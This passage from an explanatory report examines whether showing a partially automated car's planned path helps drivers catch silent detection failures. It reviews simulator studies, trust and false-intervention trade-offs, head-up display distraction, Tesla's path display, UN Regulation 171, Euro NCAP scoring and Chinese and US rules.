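Drivers with only the film watched it for an average of 473 seconds, more than half the drive. With the bars added, the average was 512 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Interruptions reduced it to 376 seconds, and interruptions with bars to 355. The interrupted groups also watched less while the film was playing, so the drop was not only due to the film being off the screen.

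*Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving*, a summary by Seeing Machines, a driver-monitoring company whose staff worked on the experiment, reports that the bars alone had negative effects. The viewing times suggest that a display is easy to ignore when something more interesting is playing next to it, but they do not establish that the bars had negative effects. A planned path might hold attention better than bars, but nobody in this experiment saw one, and the car never failed.

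The interruptions would be hard to reproduce in a silent failure. Eighteen experts had rated the film beforehand, and it stopped wherever their ratings passed a threshold. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and Rittger and colleagues saw this same requirement as a weakness of reliability displays.

Driver monitoring avoids this problem. A camera can check whether the driver's eyes are open and on the road, and the car can sound an alarm if they are not, even when the software has not detected the lorry. Volvo's test-track drivers showed that looking at the road is not always enough. Monitoring can get a driver to look up, and a path display then gives that driver the car's planned path to check.

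Another idea is to keep drivers involved by asking them to approve manoeuvres. *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* (Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a design in which the car offers the driver a task, such as a lane change, and the driver can either accept and carry it out or decline. Twenty people watched driving videos with three versions of a head-up display, showing simple lines, moving graphics or tasks, and filled in rating scales after each.

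The tasks scored highest for engagement and willingness to use the display, but lowest for visual comfort. Ratings of agency, the feeling of being in control, did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), although the paper concludes that the tasks enhanced it. It also concludes that the tasks keep attention on the road, but reports no measurements of where people looked or how they took over driving.

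Asking the driver to approve manoeuvres also doesn't help directly in a silent failure, because a car that has not detected the lorry plans to carry on as before and has no manoeuvre for the driver to approve. Frequent requests earlier in the drive could still help if they got the driver into the habit of looking up, but testing this would require eye tracking and a car that fails.

### Trust that the car has not earned

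A smooth planned path may make the car look competent even when the path leads into a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues found that average trust was higher when the path was shown, although the car failed in all six events. Trust also rose in the Munich experiment, where the car malfunctioned twice.

Average trust is a poor guide to whether a display is dangerous. Suppose drivers using one display rate their trust at 5 out of 7 whatever the path shows, while drivers using another rate theirs at 6 when the path is safe and 2 when it is unsafe. If one path in 10,000 is unsafe, the second display has the higher average, almost exactly 6, even though its users are much more suspicious of unsafe paths.

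Ratings in the Australian photograph experiment showed a pattern like the one for the second display, but they largely repeated people's answers about whether to intervene. A better test would be to ask drivers for ratings throughout a drive, as Ebinger and colleagues did, with a path display for half of them and a plan that turns unsafe partway through.

The result from Wang and colleagues is more worrying than high average trust over ordinary driving would be, because their participants rated their trust after failures. A display that calibrated trust well should have lowered it at that point. However, participants may have been rating the car together with the display, which had just helped them spot the car's mistake.

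Drivers' behaviour is more reassuring. In both the Toyota and Munich experiments, drivers with the more informative display took over earlier and crashed less, so any extra trust did not stop them from acting. A displayed path can also reveal harmless errors, such as briefly bending towards the wrong exit, which give drivers a reason to trust the car less before a serious failure. It would not reveal that the car had failed to detect an object if the path happened to avoid that object anyway.

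### Taking over when nothing is wrong

If the planned path is unsafe in one situation in 10,000, and drivers misjudge 13 per cent of paths (the overall error rate in the photograph experiment), they would wrongly intervene in about 1,300 safe situations for every unsafe one they met. Because they would also miss 13 per cent of the unsafe paths, only about one intervention in 1,500 would be justified. Most owners would presumably switch the display off long before it led to a justified intervention.

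The rate in real driving should be far lower. People in the experiment had to answer yes or no from one still picture, whereas an unsure driver can get ready to brake and watch for another second. Every photograph also showed a situation in which something could go wrong, but most stretches of road have nothing near the path to misjudge. Finally, the 13 per cent combines mistakes about safe and unsafe paths. People erred more often when the path was unsafe, so they misjudged fewer than 13 per cent of the safe paths.

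About half the paths in the photographs were unsafe, which made "yes" a sensible guess. Drivers who know that failures are rare will want stronger evidence before they intervene, so they will make fewer needless interventions but miss more failures.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, gives a rough idea of this trade-off. In the model, each look at a path leaves the driver with an impression of danger. Impressions vary along a bell curve, which has the same width for safe and unsafe paths but a higher average for unsafe ones. The driver intervenes when the impression passes a threshold. For someone who judges 87 per cent of each kind correctly, the two averages are 2.25 standard deviations apart. Raising that person's threshold has the following effect:

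| Safe paths misjudged | Needless interventions for each failure met | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 13 per cent | 1,300 | 87 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 47 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 20 per cent |

A driver who cuts needless interventions to 10 would therefore miss four in five failures. Making the path easier to read would help much more than asking drivers to be cautious. If drivers could judge 99 per cent of each kind correctly, they could keep needless interventions at 10 and still catch 94 per cent of failures.

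Most needless interventions cause only a short delay, but some are dangerous. In a Japanese simulator experiment, an automated car overtook a parked vehicle on a two-lane street with oncoming traffic, and every driver who overrode it pressed the brake. Braking halfway through overtaking can leave the car stuck in the oncoming lane.

Direct evidence on path displays is limited but favourable. It comes from the gaming-wheel test by Kondo, Narumi and colleagues (2018), *Basic study on future predicted position presentation method in automated driving system*. Toyota's later paper reports the drop in unnecessary interventions but gives no numbers.

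Fewer interventions are not always a good sign. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch video from three to nine automated vehicles at once and call for help when one seemed stuck. Normally, the border of a vehicle's video turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. Without this alert, people called for help more often, both when the vehicle needed it and when it did not.

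The amber border had therefore suppressed useful interventions as well as needless ones. Bogg and Birrell suggest that it made people think the vehicle was aware of its situation. The stops without an alert always came at the end of a session, when people may have been more ready to act, so the alert may not explain the whole difference. The vehicles also sent text messages. When a message did not request help, as none would in a silent failure, people left the vehicle alone 94 per cent of the time.

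A path display could calm drivers in the same way, so experiments need to count both missed failures and needless takeovers. Wang and colleagues treated takeovers outside their staged failures as errors. Comparing those errors between displays would show whether the path made drivers more accurate or only more willing to let the car drive.

### Graphics that hide the road

A driver can look through a graphic at a hazard and still not notice it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in cockpit simulators. Pilots using a head-up display missed 36 per cent of unexpected events outside the aircraft, such as another aircraft on the runway, compared with 27 per cent for pilots without one.

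The type of graphic seems to matter. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews this research and reports that pilots are less likely to miss things when the graphics overlay something real, such as the edges of a runway. Flight tunnels appear to have the opposite effect. A tunnel holds the pilot's attention but matches nothing outside, so the pilot can follow it without looking at anything real.

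A car's planned path falls somewhere between the two, since it lies on a real road but doesn't mark a real object. The aviation results don't show which it resembles more, because none of the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled combined a tunnel with a head-up display, and the sky is usually much emptier than a street.

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard also ran an experiment in a real car on a closed road. Twenty-four people followed another vehicle at 56 km/h while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They had to call out when the lead vehicle's brake light came on, or when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small target beside the road.

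Drivers' odds of noticing roadside objects in time were 3.0 times higher with no text than with one line of it, and 5.4 times higher than with three lines. For example, if drivers noticed 97 per cent of the objects without text, they would notice about 91 per cent with one line and 86 per cent with three. The estimates are imprecise, and the differences between one, two and three lines could be due to chance. With text, drivers also spotted the objects later, at about 35 to 38 metres instead of 46, a delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds at the speed they were driving.

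Looking straight ahead did not guarantee that drivers noticed what was in front of them. They missed the brake light ahead far more often than the mannequin at the side, though the light was on for only 2 seconds.

Reading aloud takes much more attention than glancing at a line on the road, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm from showing a path alone. They give a stronger reason not to add messages and labels to the path. *Investigating the Influence of Gaze and Context Adaptive Head Up Displays* (2022) raises a similar concern that eye-catching elements on a head-up display can distract drivers in Level 3 cars. It studies displays that adapt to the driver's gaze and the situation.

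Toyota's result also makes distraction less of a concern, since drivers with the pointers crashed less despite having more to look at. But the object in that test was straight ahead, where the pointers gave drivers a reason to look. Toyota did not test harder cases, such as a child running in from the side while the driver is checking the path.

### A path drawn in the wrong place

If the display draws the path 1 degree off, the far end of a 3-second path at 100 km/h, 83 metres ahead, will be 1.5 metres too far to one side. That is almost half the width of a lane. The error could make a safe path seem to clip a car in the next lane, or make a path that hits a lorry seem to pass beside it.

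A short delay in drawing the picture can cause such an error. A car taking a bend with an 80-metre radius at 50 km/h turns by about 10 degrees each second. If the picture is a tenth of a second out of date, the path is drawn 1 degree off, which puts the end of a 3-second path about 0.7 metres from where it should be.

Drivers might get used to these errors and start to excuse them. If the displayed path leaves the lane on every bend while the car stays in it, a driver has good reason to ignore the path, even when the car does follow it out of the lane. The experiments described so far did not test whether this happens.

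A small diagram like Toyota's avoids the problem but hides some errors in locating the lane. Researchers could measure how much error drivers tolerate by adding shifts and delays of known size to a simulated path, then counting missed failures and needless takeovers.

### After months of correct forecasts

In the earlier invented example, the software missed a dangerous object once every 20,000 kilometres. A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would see correct paths for about 16 months, on average, before the first wrong one. By then the driver may barely notice the line showing the path.

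The simulator drives were too short to show how quickly this happens. A meta-analysis that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite found that drivers take about twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as events they anticipate.

Drivers without a path display also stop paying attention over the months, so the fair comparison is between experienced owners with the display and experienced owners without it. Owners who merely stop looking at the display are no worse off than those who never had it. They would be worse off if they had come to rely on the display and checked the road less, and then stopped checking the display too.

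To find out, researchers could lend people cars with or without the display for several months, then bring them to a closed track and stage a single failure. Because each driver would experience only one failure, the experiment would need many drivers and a lot of money.

### Letting the car rescue itself

Some engineers would rather not depend on the driver at all. The fallback the Munich researchers called for could be an automatic braking system with its own sensors and software, so that it might still detect an object the main software missed.

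A rough calculation shows how the two approaches could work together. Suppose, with an invented figure, that separate braking prevents a crash in 80 of every 100 cases where the main software misses an object. In the other 20, suppose that drivers crash as often as they did in Toyota's test, 43 per cent of the time with arrows and 10 per cent with pointers. Out of 100 missed objects, the number of crashes would be:

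| | Drivers with arrows | Drivers with pointers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate braking | 43 | 10 |
| Separate braking | 9 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that the 20 remaining cases are no harder for drivers than the rest. That would be wrong in thick fog, which can blind the sensors and the driver at the same time.

Automatic emergency braking provided no such backup in the Williston, Mountain View or Tempe crashes. Tesla had not designed its system for the obstacles in the first two, and Uber had switched off the system in the Tempe car. A separate braking system also has the usual tradeoff between braking unnecessarily and missing real hazards.

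One proposal avoids that choice by changing the driver's job. The car treats every doubtful object as real, and the driver only tells it which ones it can ignore. The driver then doesn't have to spot what the software has missed, which people do badly. The proposal doesn't help with objects that the sensors fail to register even as doubtful, and a driver could mistakenly tell the car to ignore a real object.

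Automatic braking can make a path display less useful, because drivers who believe the car will avoid a crash by itself have less reason to check its path, just as some of Volvo's drivers expected the car to avoid the bag. If a second sensor can detect the lorry, the car should use it to brake, or at least to sound a warning, before anyone relies on a driver to notice a line on the windscreen.

Automatic braking and a display of the car's planned path help with different failures. Only the braking can help a driver who is asleep. But if the car is following the wrong lane marking and there is nothing in front of it yet, the braking won't activate, and a displayed path leading out of the lane may be the earliest sign the driver gets.

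## What do cars on sale show, and what do the rules require?

Tesla already sells cars that show the driver a line marking the path ahead. The main international rules for Level 2 cars do not require such a line. They require a car to announce lane changes and other manoeuvres that it starts itself. These announcements can help a driver stop a wrong lane change, but they do not show that the car is about to fail to respond to a lorry in its own lane.

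### Tesla's blue line

When a driver engages Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system under investigation in EA26002, a blue line shows the driving path, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Tesla's owner's manuals also describe a picture of the road and the objects the car has detected, which the Model S manual says include vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. The picture appears on the touchscreen in the Model Y and in the instrument cluster in the Model X, according to the manuals for those cars. The Model Y manual still describes the blue line as well.

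Drivers of these cars therefore see roughly the combination that Wang and colleagues tested, a path and detected objects, but on a screen instead of over the road. In the lorry example, software that had missed the lorry would show a blue line along an empty lane. To find the error, the driver would have to look away from the road and compare the screen with the view through the windscreen.

The display would be more useful if the software had detected the lorry but planned badly, because the screen would then show both the lorry and the planned path. Older versions of the software also showed some objects that it had detected but could not identify. FSD Beta 10.69.2 started to draw these as a pile of debris, according to *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide for enthusiasts from Not Tesla App. A driver who saw debris on the screen where a lorry stood would know that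 the car had detected something, but not whether it would stop.

We can't tell from the term "driving path" how many seconds ahead the line reaches or whether it changes when the car plans to brake. Both affect how much time the driver has to react. Once the van has moved aside, a 3-second path that shows planned speed gives the driver about 3.7 seconds to start braking for the lorry, compared with 1.3 seconds if the driver has to wait for the path to reach the lorry.

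A navigation route differs from this path. It is the series of roads and turns to the destination, and it looks the same whether or not the software has detected the lorry. Tesla's wording can make the two hard to distinguish. According to a more recent Model S manual, the car "chooses the most probable driving path" if the driver sets no destination. That seems to mean which road the car will take, whereas the blue line shows where it will drive next.

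None of the experiments described so far tested whether Tesla's line helps owners notice an object the car has missed. The on-road study by Biondi and colleagues included a Tesla but measured drivers' general alertness. The simulator studies of planned paths tested other designs, some of which were drawn directly on the road, so they are weak evidence about a line on a dashboard screen.

### What a car must announce under the UN rules

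*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has the most detailed rules on what information a Level 2 car must give its driver. The regulation's term for Level 2 systems is "driver control assistance systems". In countries that apply it, manufacturers must show an approval authority that a type of car complies.

The car must tell the driver about:

- whether the system is active or on stand-by
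- a manoeuvre in progress, and manoeuvres the car intends to make
- anything the driver needs to do
- a limit of the system that the car has detected it is reaching or approaching
- any failure the car has detected

The last two items depend on detection, so they do not cover a silent failure. The item about intended manoeuvres could cover one, because a car can announce a plan without detecting that the plan is wrong. But the regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so braking or keeping the same speed in the lane does not count.

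The original text said that, where possible, the car should give at least 3 seconds' notice of a manoeuvre it starts itself, but it left the detailed requirements for such manoeuvres blank. A later supplement removed references to these manoeuvres from the original text to prevent misreadings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. All 41 parties present voted for the supplement.

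Manoeuvres that the car starts itself come under an amended version, the 01 series, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025. This version sets no fixed 3-second notice period. The car must aim to inform the driver early enough to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, allowing for the manoeuvre's complexity and the number of other road users nearby. The driver must also have time to reject the manoeuvre or take over.

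One reason to drop the fixed figure is that three seconds may be plenty for moving into an empty lane but too little for merging between two lorries. But a fixed minimum is easier to test, and "aim to" is a weak requirement. According to the original regulation's introduction, the phrase applies to requirements that a system should generally meet but cannot always meet.

The 01 series adds several safeguards:

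- The notice must be visual, and the direction indicators alone do not count.
- A lane change also needs a second kind of signal, such as a sound, unless the car has established that the driver saw the visual one.
- The car must not start a manoeuvre if it has asked the driver to look at the road in the previous 7 seconds.
- It may start manoeuvres itself only on motorways, and only while its reminders to hold the wheel are active.

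If the car has missed a motorcycle in the next lane and plans to move into its path, the announcement looks exactly like one for a safe lane change. But it still gives the driver a reason to check the mirror and time to refuse, even if the driver has not noticed that the motorcycle is missing from the display.

The regulation lets the car give less notice when a collision is imminent, defined as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent. For a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, that means the last 2.8 seconds before impact. A late swerve like the one Uber's software planned at Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, would fall under this exception.

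The table shows what these rules would give the driver in several kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | What the car must tell the driver |
|---|---|
| It misses the lorry and does not brake | Only that the system is active |
| It plans a lane change into a motorcycle it has missed | The planned lane change, with time to reject it |
| It follows a wrong marking out of its lane | Nothing in advance, because the software believes it is staying in its lane |
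| Fog blinds its cameras and it detects this | That it has reached a limit |
| Fog blinds its cameras and it does not detect this | Only that the system is active |

One short rule comes closer to requiring a forecasting interface. The car's messages and signals must help the driver understand the system's "intended control outputs", which could include planned braking. A path coloured by planned speed would show this well. But the rule does not specify a path or any other particular picture, or how far ahead the forecast must reach, so a manufacturer could try to satisfy it with something much simpler.

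### Failures the car cannot detect

The UN regulation deals with silent failures more directly in its rules for manufacturers. To get a car approved, the manufacturer must first list the system limits that the car cannot detect and explain to the approval authority why failing to detect them does not make the system unsafe. NHTSA similarly asked Tesla in July 2026 which kinds of poor visibility FSD cannot recognise, but only after nine crashes.

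The display does not show drivers that answer. They are entitled to free information about the system's capabilities and limits, but such general knowledge was not enough for some drivers on Volvo's test track, and drivers cannot tell from it when the car has failed to detect a particular lorry.

The regulation also requires every car with such a system to have automatic emergency braking as a backup. While active, the Level 2 system must not switch off or suppress that braking. Uber's test car at Tempe would have failed this requirement because the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off. The rule does not guarantee that the emergency braking system will detect everything the main software misses.

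Under the 01 series, systems that start manoeuvres themselves or allow hands-off driving must also avoid a collision in certain tests. In one test, the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lane, as the van does in the lorry example. Requiring systems to pass this test makes the failure less likely, which helps the driver more than any display. But a car that passes on a test track may still fail to detect a lorry that has an unusual shape or is in low sun.

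The manufacturer has to design the car so that the driver can control the result when a failure does occur. In hands-off driving, the design must allow time for the driver to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel, normally at least 1 second. This minimum is low, since drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator took about 0.8 seconds on average just to move their hands and override the steering. The time is counted from the alert, and a silent failure doesn't give one.

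### When checking the display counts as looking away

The UN rules on driver monitoring affect where a path display can usefully go. The car must track the driver's gaze, and the dashboard and instrument panel do not count as areas relevant to driving. If a driver studies a diagram there for 5 seconds, the car must prompt them to look at the road. This is sensible because the hazards are on the road, but it limits how carefully a driver can check a plan shown on the dashboard. A head-up display suits the rules better if the manufacturer can show that the driver is looking through it at the road.

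The time limits are too long to help someone who looks away at the wrong moment. In hands-off motorway driving, the request must come within 5 seconds of the driver looking away at speeds up to 60 km/h. The limit falls steadily above that speed, to about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. If a driver at 100 km/h looked down just as the van moved aside, 5.4 seconds before impact, a request at the limit would come 1.3 seconds before impact. That is too late even for hard braking, which has to start 1.7 seconds before impact.

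The limits are still much tighter than Autopilot's were at the time of the Williston crash, when the first reminder to hold the wheel could take minutes to appear. They should prevent long periods of inattention like those in the Tempe and Mountain View crashes. However, the regulation's introduction says that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. A driver who looks at a lorry and expects the car to brake for it would pass the gaze check.

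### More freedom for the car in 2026

In June 2026, the committee that votes on UN vehicle regulations adopted another version of Regulation No. 171, the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). At the same session, it adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, the UN's term for Level 3 and above.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records Norway's reservations about the 02 series in GRVA, the UN working party that prepared it. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but was concerned that allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated ones. Such changes make supervision difficult, because drivers remain responsible for catching every error while having less and less to do.

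China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again. The task force's chair replied that each new version added uses for the systems and was not meant to correct safety problems. GRVA's chair invited countries to send safety data. A useful study would compare how often drivers reject wrong manoeuvres under different kinds of notice, because crash records alone cannot show this.

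A proposal for the 01 series would also define "highway-like" roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), these would have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier or other separation between directions, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. The road at Williston would not have qualified, because traffic could turn across it. Norway asked what safety benefit the new category would bring, and France said it was meant only for the 02 series.

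### Points for showing the vehicle ahead

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, cannot keep a car off the market, but manufacturers want good ratings. Its *Assisted Driving* (2026) grades Level 2 systems out of 200 points. The points for keeping the driver engaged include up to 25 for showing the system's status, but none of those 25 are for showing the planned path.

Some points are for showing whether the car has detected a vehicle ahead. An indicator earns 2.5 points if it is in the instrument cluster or on a head-up display, in line with the driver's view, and another 1.25 if it is always on. In the lorry example, this symbol would disappear when the van changed lanes and would not come back for the lorry. A driver who saw the lorry and checked the symbol could discover the failure before the car should have started to brake. The missing symbol is a simple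 version of the missing box and has the same weakness.

Euro NCAP gives manufacturers little incentive to fit the symbol. It earns 3.75 points, less than 2 per cent of the total, and sometimes those points do not change the result. Euro NCAP scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged separately, and counts only the lower score, to stop manufacturers from adding assistance without keeping the driver involved. If a car scores 80 for assistance and 90 for engagement, removing the symbol cuts engagement to 86.25 but leaves the result at 80.

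Another 5 points are for using green to show that assistance is on. This could clash with a path display that uses colour to show speed. In the Australian design, green means the car plans to accelerate, so a driver used to green meaning all is well might misread a green path leading towards a lorry.

Euro NCAP also gives points when the car clearly signals a drop in assistance caused by a problem it has detected, such as a blocked sensor or bad weather. A driving test in the same protocol, in which the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, is more relevant to the lorry because it checks whether the car responds at all.

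### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*), so it does not yet apply to cars on sale in December 2026. Its number is GB 47955-2026 (MarkLines, 2026, *China officially releases mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems*).

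The standard covers basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted systems. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on the systems' functions, data recording, manufacturers' safety guarantees, human-machine interaction, and user instructions and training. Interaction is broad enough that a status light would satisfy some of the possible rules but give the driver no information about the lorry. If a rule required cars to display planned braking, the display would expose the failure.

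The data-recording rules could also help investigators explain crashes. In several of the US crashes, the public cannot tell whether the car had detected the obstacle. Records of what the software detected, what it planned and what the screen showed would let investigators determine whether a failure was silent and whether a display could have revealed it. Recording only speed and whether the system was on would not be enough.

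In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, rather than getting approval before sale as in the UN system. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. For silent failures, it therefore tends to examine a display after people have crashed in cars that have it, as it is doing in EA26002. A recall there could require better detection of poor visibility and earlier warnings. Drivers would then be alerted to some failures that are now silent, but they would still need another way to spot the ones that the improved software missed.
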